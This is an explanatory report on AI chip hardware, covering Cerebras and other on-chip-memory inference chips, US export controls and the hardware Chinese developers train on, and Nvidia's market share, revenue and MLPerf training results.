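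Weight streaming would be too slow for inference, because the chips need all the weights again for every new token. Streaming the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model at 150 gigabytes per second would take almost a second per token. Cerebras instead divides the weights among several of its wafer-sized chips and keeps them there, so the cores can read them at the full speed of the on-chip memory. Four third-generation chips, with 44 gigabytes each, can hold a model of this size.

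This makes Cerebras systems very fast. According to Sacra, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model from February 2026, generates more than 1,000 tokens per second on them. GamesBeat's *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss* reports that OpenAI has agreed to a deal with Cerebras worth more than $20 billion. Cerebras was also a launch partner for GPT-5.6 Sol (Cerebras, 2026). These arrangements do not make Cerebras a supplier of training hardware to OpenAI.

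Cerebras raised $6.4 billion in its stock market listing in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, cloud and other services brought in $141.9 million, more than three times as much as a year earlier and two-thirds of all revenue. Hardware sales fell by 29% to $68.9 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). The figures point to a shift from training towards inference, although the categories don't match those uses exactly, since a customer can buy a system for either purpose. In November Cerebras announced a deal with Microsoft, according to Wheatley's *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (2026).

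Cerebras still depends on a few buyers. Its OpenAI contract alone is worth about 40 times its 2025 revenue of $510 million, and TechInsights' *Cerebras S-1, Episode Two* (2026) lists customer concentration as a significant risk.

### On-chip memory in fast inference

Two other American startups followed a similar path. One of them, SambaNova, makes chips that combine on-chip memory with HBM and ordinary server memory. Ríos and colleagues list BLOOMChat, a 176-billion-parameter chatbot from 2023, as a model trained on these chips, but SambaNova only fine-tuned it. The underlying model, BLOOM, had already been pretrained on 384 Nvidia A100s.

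SambaNova now works with Intel, which had considered buying it. CRN reports that the two companies designed a system in which GPUs process the user's prompt and SambaNova's chips generate the answer. *Crescent Island*, an August 2026 presentation by two Intel engineers (Mohan and Jiang, 2026), has a slide of Intel's accelerators for AI agents that includes SambaNova's SN50 and Intel's own GPUs but not Gaudi.

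Groq designed its chip for inference from the start. The first version had about 230 megabytes of SRAM and no HBM. Peake notes that Nvidia absorbed most of the company in a $20 billion deal. In March 2026, Nvidia announced that it would sell a new Groq chip to work alongside its Rubin GPUs.

Amazon's Trainium3SR divides the work the same way. Trainium3 processes the prompt and the SRAM chip generates the answer, according to *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026). Nvidia, Intel and Amazon have all paired a conventional accelerator with a second chip for fast output, and Cerebras has similar partnerships with AMD and Amazon.

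The small capacity of on-chip memory remains expensive even when serving models. In an 8-bit format, the 1.1 trillion weights of Amazon's Ergo would fill 25 of Cerebras's latest wafers or almost 4,800 of Groq's first chips, whereas a single GB200 rack could hold twelve copies. On-chip memory makes sense when customers will pay extra for speed, as many do for coding assistants.

### Why none became a frontier training chip

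A shortage of fast memory explains much of Graphcore's failure with large models, but not Gaudi's, since Gaudi 2 had 96 gigabytes of HBM and Gaudi 3 had 128, compared with 80 on the H100. For Cerebras, weight streaming replaced the limit on model size with a limit on how many wafers could usefully work together.

Immature software is the best-supported explanation for Gaudi's poor sales. Intel blamed it for the missed sales target, and the MLPerf results support this, since a software update alone doubled Gaudi 2's speed in five months. Peddie also attributes Graphcore's poor sales to the burden of leaving CUDA. But software cannot be the whole explanation. Amazon's Trainium also had serious software problems, and Anthropic still used it because its engineers could write their own low-level code.

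Trainium also had a large buyer with a reason to persist, which Gaudi and Graphcore lacked. Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Google trains its own models on TPUs. Such a buyer finds a chip's faults, helps fix them and places the orders that pay for the next version. Cerebras had G42, and their partnership produced the largest models known to have been trained from scratch on Cerebras hardware. But cause and effect could also run the other way. Large developers may have stayed away from Gaudi and Graphcore's IPU because they tested them and preferred Nvidia's GPUs.

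Peddie argues that SoftBank can guarantee Graphcore customers because it controls both the chip designer and some of the data centres that would use the chips. If Izanagi sells well only within SoftBank's own projects, that would suggest that Graphcore's problems went beyond the lack of a buyer.

Bad timing made Graphcore's and Intel's weaknesses worse. Graphcore chose how much memory to put on its chips just before language models grew 500-fold. Intel released Gaudi 3 in eight-chip servers in 2024, when Nvidia was about to ship racks of 72 GPUs. Cerebras was luckier, because demand for very fast answers grew just as it launched its inference service.

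Cerebras's training hardware is also the hardest of the three to judge. Nobody has published a training run on its systems large enough to show how well weight streaming would work at frontier scale, and the company may have moved away from training only because inference paid better.

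## What do Chinese developers train on?

Chinese developers that have disclosed the hardware used to train a leading language model have usually named Nvidia GPUs. Huawei has trained very large models on its own Ascend chips, and a few other companies have disclosed training on them. The developers of the newest Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek models have not said which chips they used. US export controls limit their choice of chips and probably discourage disclosure, since a company that trained on banned GPUs would have good reason not to say so.

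### US export controls since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. Nvidia responded to the first two versions by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits.

| Date | New rule or decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed for chips above limits on both arithmetic and link speed | Stops A100 and H100 sales; Nvidia makes the A800 and H800 |
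| October 2023 | Link speed no longer matters | Stops A800 and H800 sales; Nvidia makes the H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | Stops H20 sales for three months |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Allows sales to approved Chinese companies |
| November 2026 | Licence needed for chips that Chinese companies will use remotely | Restricts renting abroad |

For the A800 and H800, Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed that matters for AI and slowed the links between chips. The H800's NVLink bandwidth is 400 gigabytes per second, against 900 for the H100. The 2023 rule ruled out this approach, so the H20 has only about 15% of the H100's BF16 speed. That makes it poor for pretraining, but it has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster, so it is good for inference and rollouts. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 halt, according to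 Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Their combined arithmetic speed equalled that of only about 220,000 H100s.

The United States cleared the H20 again in July 2025 (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*), but this time Beijing restricted imports. Much the same happened with the H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The conditions include third-party testing in the United States and safeguards on remote access, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette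 Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, but she did not explain why.

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia GPUs by renting them in other countries. This was still legal in August 2026, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), and it was unclear whether BIS could regulate cloud services at all, because its powers concern the movement of goods. The November rule instead requires a licence from anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents.

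Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. An H100 scores about 15,800 and a GB200 about 40,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s or 300 GB200s (just over four NVL72 racks). The rule counts linked data centres together, so a customer can't avoid it by splitting a job between them.

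The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes companies headquartered in the United States. It took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, so some Chinese developers may still be training on rented GPUs abroad in December 2026.

### DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s

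DeepSeek, a developer based in Hangzhou, trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, an export-limited chip, according to its December 2024 technical report. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days, and later stages brought the total to 2.788 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments.

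Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the standard rule, roughly a twelfth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B. Each GPU therefore averaged about 340 trillion FLOP/s, not counting attention. Nvidia's software later reached 368 trillion with the same model on H100s, so the H800's slower links slowed DeepSeek's training surprisingly little.

The team did this by designing the model and its training software to suit the network. To limit traffic, it avoided tensor parallelism, split the layers into 16 groups and spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers.

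The experts still created a lot of traffic, because the router sends each token to eight of the 256 experts in a layer. Each GPU could send 50 gigabytes per second between servers and, in practice, about 160 over NVLink within a server. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The token crossed the slower network once for each of those servers, and NVLink then carried it to the right GPUs. Because NVLink was a little over three times as fast, a token could be sent to about three experts in each server before NVLink became the bottleneck.

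Even then, exchanging tokens took about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek hid most of the delay with a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds data into the pipeline from both ends so that a GPU can calculate for one piece of the batch while it sends another. The team also reserved 20 of each GPU's 132 processors (about 15%) for communication work that faster links might have made unnecessary.

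Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, also trained on H800s. Its July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes a model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to DeepSeek-V3's total. Nvidia could no longer sell H800s to China by then, so Moonshot presumably used older stock.

### Training on Huawei's Ascend chips

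Huawei has published the strongest evidence that Ascend chips can train a large language model. In May 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Utilisation was 30%, up from 18.9% in an earlier setup on about 4,000 chips.

Huawei first simulated many possible model shapes to find one that would run well on the hardware. Its engineers then split the exchange of tokens into two steps, one between servers and one inside them, and overlapped this exchange with calculation. To save memory, they recomputed some activations and temporarily moved others to the host computer. They also predicted which experts would be busiest and rearranged them so that no chip had much more work than the rest. Huawei later reported raising utilisation to 41%.

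A utilisation of 30% is respectable for a model of this kind, but an Ascend chip's peak speed is lower than an H800's. Huawei reports a total speed of 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 240 per chip. DeepSeek's figures work out at about 1,540 per H800, more than six times as many, on a model with nearly the same number of active parameters. Some of the difference arises because DeepSeek used the FP8 number format, which Ascend chips of that generation lacked. At Huawei's speed, 6,000 Ascend chips would take about 117 days to process DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, which 2,048 H800s processed in 54 days.

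In July 2025, an anonymous group argued that the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a smaller Huawei model, were suspiciously similar to those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Huawei denied that it had built on another company's model. The accusation does not affect the speeds Huawei measured for Pangu Ultra MoE, because a chip's speed does not depend on whether the weights were copied.

Outside Huawei, the clearest case of a developer training on Huawei's Ascend chips is Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models. The United States put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025. A year later, Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Ascend servers. However, the part of GLM-Image that interprets the prompt started from an older language model, GLM-4-9B, and in the announcement Zhipu did not say what hardware it had trained that model on. GLM-Image is also far smaller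 than Zhipu's main language models.

China Telecom has said that it trained a 115-billion-parameter language model on Chinese hardware. Ríos and colleagues list an older model, Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan from 2021, as trained on a mix of Ascend chips and Nvidia GPUs.

### Joining many weaker chips

Huawei compensates for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its Ascend 910C combines two processor dies in one package and reaches about 780 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, less than a third of a GB200's speed. The 2025 CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of these chips in one scale-up network, so tensor and expert parallelism can extend well beyond a single server.

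Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 can connect its 72 GPUs with copper because they share a rack. Huawei's system fills 16 racks, and copper cannot carry such fast signals that far. Huawei therefore uses thousands of optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back. The system reaches about 300 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in BF16, compared with 180 × 10¹⁵ for the NVL72, and has more than three times as much memory.

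SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws about 559 kilowatts and a GB200 NVL72 about 145, counting all the equipment in each system. For the same peak speed, Huawei's system uses 2.3 times as much power. To match the 100,000 GPUs that pretrained GPT-6 Astra, a developer would need about 320,000 Ascend 910Cs in more than 830 CloudMatrix systems, which would draw around 465 megawatts instead of 200. China can add electricity more easily than it can obtain advanced chips, so the extra power use may be acceptable, but more chips and optical links also mean more parts that can fail and stop a training run.

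Most of the inefficiency comes from manufacturing. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all other AI chips, but US rules cut Huawei off from it. SemiAnalysis found that Huawei relied largely on a stockpile of TSMC-made dies in 2024 and 2025. Once those ran out, Huawei would depend on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which SemiAnalysis expected to have enough capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that controls on chipmaking equipment have limited SMIC to 7-nanometre technology, which is several years old. The resulting transistors are larger and use more power than those in Nvidia's current GPUs.

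Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950, continues the same approach by linking 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. Huawei announced it in September 2025 and planned to release it in the fourth quarter of 2026. The chips add support for FP8 arithmetic, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. The whole system would match the peak FP8 speed of about 1,600 GB200s, or 23 NVL72 racks, and occupy 160 cabinets.

### DeepSeek after V3

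DeepSeek has confirmed that it used Nvidia GPUs to train two of its best-known models, V3 and R1. Besides the V3 report, it published details in 2025 of how it trained R1, its first widely used reasoning model. It built R1 on V3 and ran the reinforcement learning on 512 H800s. It also acknowledged using A100s for preparatory experiments.

Everything known about Ascend training at DeepSeek comes from news reports. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to train R1's successor, R2, on Ascend chips. Its unnamed sources said that DeepSeek never completed a successful training run on them, even with a team of Huawei engineers in its office, and went back to Nvidia GPUs for training while keeping Ascend for inference. They blamed unstable chips, slow links and weaker software. Their explanation is plausible because unstable chips disrupt a long training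 run much more than they disrupt inference. DeepSeek did not confirm the story.

DeepSeek V4 followed in April 2026, and reports on it are more favourable to Huawei. Ríos and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, adapted it to run well on Huawei's, and serves it on the Ascend 950. Even if these reports are right, Nvidia GPUs could have done the pretraining while Ascend chips generated the rollouts. DeepSeek has not said in its published documents that it trained any model on Ascend.

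DeepSeek has been more open about preparing its models for Chinese chips. When it released V3.1 in August 2025, it said the model used an FP8 format designed for the next generation of domestic chips. This shows that DeepSeek was working with Chinese chipmakers, but the format could be used for inference as well as training.

In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest GPUs. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this.

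### Kimi, Qwen and GLM

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and its scores came close to those of the latest American models. Within days, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of breaking export rules. In a post quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia GB300s and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Kratsios may have seen intelligence that isn't public, but he published no evidence and said only that training was the likely use.

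Bloomberg later obtained loan documents that describe a deal for Moonshot to rent 32 Nvidia B300 servers in the Chinese city of Qingyang. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, puts the price at $64.8 million, which Bloomberg estimated was about 350% above the American rate. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner. These servers did not train the original Kimi K3, because the deal dates from August, a month after the model's release. They would also hold only 256 GPUs, at the usual eight per server.

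Alibaba has not disclosed the training hardware for its newest Qwen models. The Information reported in September 2025 that Alibaba had begun training smaller models on chips from T-Head, its in-house chip designer. When Alibaba presented T-Head's Zhenwu 810E in January 2026, it said it used these chips to both train and run Qwen, but did not say which models or how much of the work was done on them. Ríos and colleagues conclude from public reports that Alibaba uses both Nvidia's chips and its own.

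Zhipu's claims about training its newer language models on Ascend are narrower than those others often make. When Zhipu released GLM-5 in February 2026, it listed Ascend and several other Chinese chips as hardware that could run the model. Some websites turned this into a claim that Zhipu had trained GLM-5 entirely on Ascend.

Any of these companies may also have trained abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres in Southeast Asia. The Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with training data on 60 hard drives in their luggage and trained a model on about 300 rented servers. If each server had eight GPUs, the total would be well above the new threshold.

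A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary cannot legally buy the chips itself without a licence. This requirement dates from November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, and BIS restated it in guidance of 31 May 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that the guidance followed questions about whether Chinese companies had obtained Blackwell GPUs through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

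| Model | Date | Chip | Number | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | H800 | 2,048 | Very strong: detailed technical report |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reinforcement learning) | January 2025 | H800 | 512 | Strong: DeepSeek's publication |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | May 2025 | Ascend | About 6,000 | Strong: Huawei's technical report |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | H800 | Not known | Strong: technical report |
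| GLM-Image | January 2026 | Ascend | Not known | Good: Zhipu's announcement, but an older model supplied some of the starting weights |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | Reportedly Nvidia and Ascend | Not known | Weak: press reports |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Possibly GB300 | Not known | Weak: a US official's accusation |
| Latest Qwen models | 2026 | Probably Nvidia and T-Head | Not known | Weak: general statements and press reports |

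### How many chips smugglers bring in

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The estimate leaves out GPUs that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so the researchers estimated the total at each of those points. For the first estimate, they collected indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Two cases make up almost 90% of that. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that appears to have about 50,000 fewer GPUs in its data centres than it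 imported.

Epoch AI then reduced the total to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. As a simplified example, suppose that three-quarters of the alleged Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China, for a total of about 190,000 H100-equivalents. If 80% of the reporting is accurate, 150,000 remain. If the authorities and journalists find only a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 600,000. The full model repeats this calculation many times with randomly drawn values, and its median for this method is 530,000.

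The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by how many chips each sells. For 2024, it uses ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year for each. Middle values of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each would give 120,000 chips for that year. The researchers add some chips for buyers who bypass these sellers, and for 2025 they allow for larger operations while the H20 was banned. This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents for both years. The final figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on the first.

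The detection rate is the weakest assumption. Epoch AI uses a range of 10 to 80%, based partly on how often investigators catch tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a different rate could change the total by a factor of several. The seller estimate also borrows much of its method from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, so agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, with an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s, but described the data as patchy and probably unreliable.

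Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could differences in how the countries count goods that pass through a third country.

Even a correct total would be weak evidence about frontier training, because it wouldn't show how many chips each buyer has. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, which is enough for fine-tuning but not for pretraining a frontier model. Another described an order for 2,000, about the size of DeepSeek-V3's cluster. A few buyers with orders that large could matter more for frontier training than hundreds of small ones.

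### Do the controls hold back Chinese training?

Supporters of the controls point to how little computing power Huawei can supply. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even on those assumptions, Huawei's total computing power would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's chips are improving and its sales are growing. Epoch AI adds that many developers share the supply of Huawei's Ascend chips and that the chips tend to have more defects, which makes it hard to assemble a large, reliable cluster.

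Chinese developers' behaviour supports this view. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip bans were a bigger problem for the company than money. Some developers pay several times the American rent for a B300 server, which they would not do if Ascend chips were an equal substitute. According to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, the November rule and American developers' efforts to stop others from training on their models' output now threaten methods Chinese companies have long relied on.

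Kimi K3's high scores are weak evidence that the controls fail to slow training. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot reached that level by evading the controls and learning from an American model's answers. If he is wrong, it used less hardware than its American rivals, as DeepSeek did for V3. In that case the controls may still have delayed Moonshot or kept it from training a better model.

Critics argue that the controls do more for Huawei than for the United States. The controls gave Chinese developers a strong reason to put up with Ascend's faults, a reason no large developer had with Gaudi or Graphcore's IPU. Each model a company adapts to Ascend improves Huawei's software and makes the next one easier to adapt, and those gains would remain if the United States lifted the controls. DeepSeek's reported progress from a failed run in 2025 to a model partly trained on Ascend in 2026 fits this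 argument, if both reports are true.

The controls are only part of the cause. Huawei introduced its first Ascend training chip in 2019, three years before the first broad chip controls, and Beijing has kept out H200s that Washington was willing to sell. The Chinese government apparently prefers domestic chips even when it can have American ones, though being cut off has surely strengthened that preference.

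A ban on Nvidia GPUs makes customers turn to Huawei, while a ban on advanced chipmaking equipment limits how many good chips Huawei can sell them. The United States could relax the GPU ban and keep the equipment ban, and the January 2026 decision on the H200 was a step in that direction. Chinese developers would then have more GPUs for training in the short term, and Huawei would have fewer captive customers.

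## How large is Nvidia's lead, and what sustains it?

Nvidia is the largest supplier of AI accelerators by every common measure, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. By the end of 2025 it had sold about half of all AI chips and supplied about two-thirds of their computing power. Its share of spending is almost certainly higher. No published figure covers training alone.

### Shares of chips and computing power

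Epoch AI estimates that the five biggest designers of AI chips had delivered around 20 million chips in total by the end of 2025. Nvidia supplied half of the chips and over 66% of the computing power, so its chips were on average about twice as fast as its rivals'. Google came second, mostly with TPUs for its own data centres. Amazon, AMD and Huawei had smaller shares.

Epoch AI updated its overview in November 2026, but these shares still describe late 2025. Even a large change in 2026 would move them slowly, because they cover several years of sales. If the world's stock of computing power doubled in a year and Nvidia supplied half of the new capacity, its share would fall from 66% to 58%.

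The data also slightly overstate Nvidia's lead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023 and the others from 2024, so it omits some of the rivals' older chips. It also omits the chips that Meta and Microsoft design.

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but not the number of GPUs it sells, so Epoch AI estimates that number from revenue. It takes the revenue from Nvidia's compute business, which excludes networking equipment, and uses executives' comments to split it among GPU models. It then divides each model's share by an estimated price. For example, Blackwell GPUs brought in about $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 costs $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, which gives between 260,000 and 330,000 GPUs.

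Shipment figures that Huang disclosed in late 2025 provide a check on this method. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China, but he counted each Blackwell GPU's two dies separately, so the Blackwell total was 3 million GPUs. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper GPUs, which is close, and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs, which is about 15% too low.

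The estimates for other companies are less certain. For TPUs, Epoch AI estimates how much Google pays Broadcom and divides that by an estimated price per chip. It has the least confidence in its Trainium figures, which rest on one disclosure from Amazon, information about Amazon's data centres and a few analysts' estimates.

The shares of computing power are measured in H100-equivalents, which compare chips only by peak 8-bit speed and ignore memory and networking. In Nvidia's tests, a GB300 trained DeepSeek-V3 about 3.4 times as fast as an H100, but it counts as only 2.5 H100-equivalents. The error could be larger when comparing chips from different companies, and it could go in either direction.

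None of these figures isolates training, because Epoch AI counts every chip a company has received. Some are not yet installed, and companies use many of the rest to answer users' questions or recommend videos. Calculating Nvidia's share of training would require each company's chip-hours by purpose, which no company publishes. The share could be above two-thirds, since Amazon's chips seem to be used for a lot of inference, or below it, since Google trains Gemini on TPUs and Anthropic trains partly on them.

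### Revenue

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion, or about 93%. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives net income as $65.3 billion. AMD's data-centre business, which includes ordinary server processors, took in $8.5 billion in its third quarter, less than a twelfth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Kress was running Nvidia when it published these results, but the board reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November.

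Nvidia's share of revenue overstates its share of computing power because some of its largest rivals use their own chips at cost. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8%. At that margin, a GPU that costs $10,000 to make sells for about $40,000. Google pays its suppliers for TPUs but adds no profit margin of its own when it uses them.

Suppose a TPU does the same work as that GPU and costs Google $15,000. If Google installs as many TPUs as Nvidia sells GPUs, each company supplies half the computing power, but Nvidia receives 73% of the spending. A ranking of chip companies by revenue would not count the TPUs that Google uses itself as sales.

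Nvidia's customer mix gives a hint of how much in-house chips are displacing its GPUs. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's securities filing, divides data-centre revenue into two groups. The largest cloud and internet companies spent $60.1 billion, while smaller clouds, industrial companies and other businesses spent $47.5 billion, 195% more than a year earlier. By subtraction, the first group's spending grew only about 70%.

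The largest companies are the most likely to have their own chips, which may be replacing GPUs and slowing growth among them. But some of the demand may only have moved to the second group, because OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, also rent GPUs from the smaller clouds in that group.

### Training speed in MLPerf

Nvidia might lead because its chips train models fastest. The main public comparison of training speed is MLPerf Training, which the industry consortium MLCommons runs about twice a year. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, the benchmark measures how fast a system can train a model to a target quality. A shorter number format therefore helps only if its faster steps save more time than any extra steps add.

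Entrants repeat each test several times, because random choices in training affect how quickly a model learns. In the closed division, all entrants must train the same model with essentially the same method, so that the results reflect the hardware and its software. The open division allows more changes.

The MLPerf tests cover only a tiny part of a real training run. In June 2026, Nvidia completed the DeepSeek-V3 test in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300s, which is about 276 GPU-hours. DeepSeek's own pretraining took 2.66 million GPU-hours, though on slower chips. The results are therefore good evidence of a system's speed, but not of whether it can run for two months without too many failures.

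The table gives Nvidia's fastest results from the June round and the improvement per GPU that Nvidia (2026) reported in November for Vera Rubin, its newest generation.

| Test | Fastest Nvidia time in June | Vera Rubin's speed relative to GB300 in November |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300s | 2 times on 1,024 GPUs |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GB200s | Not tested |
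| Qwen3.5 397B, reinforcement learning | Not tested | 1.4 times on 64 GPUs |
| gpt-oss 20B | 7.43 minutes on 512 GB300s | 1.6 times on 64 GPUs |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.46 minutes on 1,024 GB200s | 1.6 times on 72 GPUs |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 0.4 minutes on 512 GB300s | 1.5 times on 72 GPUs |
| FLUX.1, image generation | 17.1 minutes on 512 GB300s | 1.5 times on 72 GPUs |
| Recommendation model (changed between rounds) | 0.67 minutes on 64 GB300s | 1.4 times on 128 GPUs |

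Vera Rubin's largest gain, on DeepSeek-V3, is well below the increase in peak speed. A Rubin GPU's quoted peak FP8 speed is 3.5 times that of a GB300, if both figures are for dense arithmetic.

Nvidia systems had the fastest time on all seven tests in November. These times are weak evidence of how fast a single chip is, because entrants choose how many to use. Nvidia's fastest DeepSeek-V3 result used 10,240 GB300s, while its largest entry with the newer Vera Rubin chips used 1,024 GPUs.

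#### Results from other chips

AMD first entered the training tests itself in 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* reports that AMD's MI325X matched Nvidia's H200 at fine-tuning a language model. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were already available, so AMD had matched Nvidia's previous generation.

In June 2026, AMD entered the MI325X, MI350X and MI355X in three MLPerf Training v6.0 tests: fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, training Llama 3.1 8B and training FLUX.1 (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission*). It did not enter the two largest tests, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. AMD (2026) says this was the first time it submitted results from more than one server.

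Google has entered MLPerf Training on and off. In the 2025 round that AMD joined, it submitted one TPU result, for image generation on Trillium. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) lists neither Google nor Amazon among the entrants in the next round, in November 2025. A year later Google (2026) published ten results, some on Ironwood TPUs and some on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Schilling's *MLPerf Training v6.1* (2026), on the German site Hardwareluxx, describes Google in its headline as keeping pace with Nvidia.

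*NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that only Nvidia's chips had results on every test in that round, so TPUs and AMD GPUs must each have missed at least one. Nvidia's hardware accounted for 80% of the entries in the closed division, but that share partly reflects how many companies sell or rent it. Twenty partner organisations submitted results on Nvidia systems.

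MLCommons (2026) listed 24 entrants to its MLPerf benchmark in June, and Amazon, Intel, Huawei and Cerebras were not among them. A company that expected to win would have good reason to enter, so the absence of these four counts slightly against their chips. But preparing an entry takes skilled engineers, and Amazon may prefer to have them work on Anthropic's models. The lack of an MLPerf result has not stopped Anthropic from using more than a million Trainium2 chips.

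### Inference costs

MLPerf Training measures training time but does not compare prices. SemiAnalysis compares chips by cost, but its tests cover inference, not training. It divides each system's output by its total cost of ownership, which includes the purchase price, electricity and other running costs.

The September 2026 tests that favoured Ironwood compared it with Nvidia's B200 and B300 in FP8. Two months later, *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reported that both TPUs and Trainium3 matched or beat the GB300 on the cost of generating tokens. In a test that replayed real sessions of AI coding agents, Trainium3 delivered more output per dollar than every other accelerator except Vera Rubin, whether the system was set up to answer quickly or to serve many users at once. It did less well on the delay before an answer's first token.

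Chen and colleagues thank Amazon's engineers for explaining Trainium3 and helping to validate the experiments. That help probably improved the chip's performance in their tests, so ordinary customers may not get the same results. They attribute Trainium3's advantage partly to Amazon's low costs and partly to the chip's design. For example, they found that Trainium3 can use its full memory bandwidth when moving small pieces of data, while Nvidia's GPUs can't.

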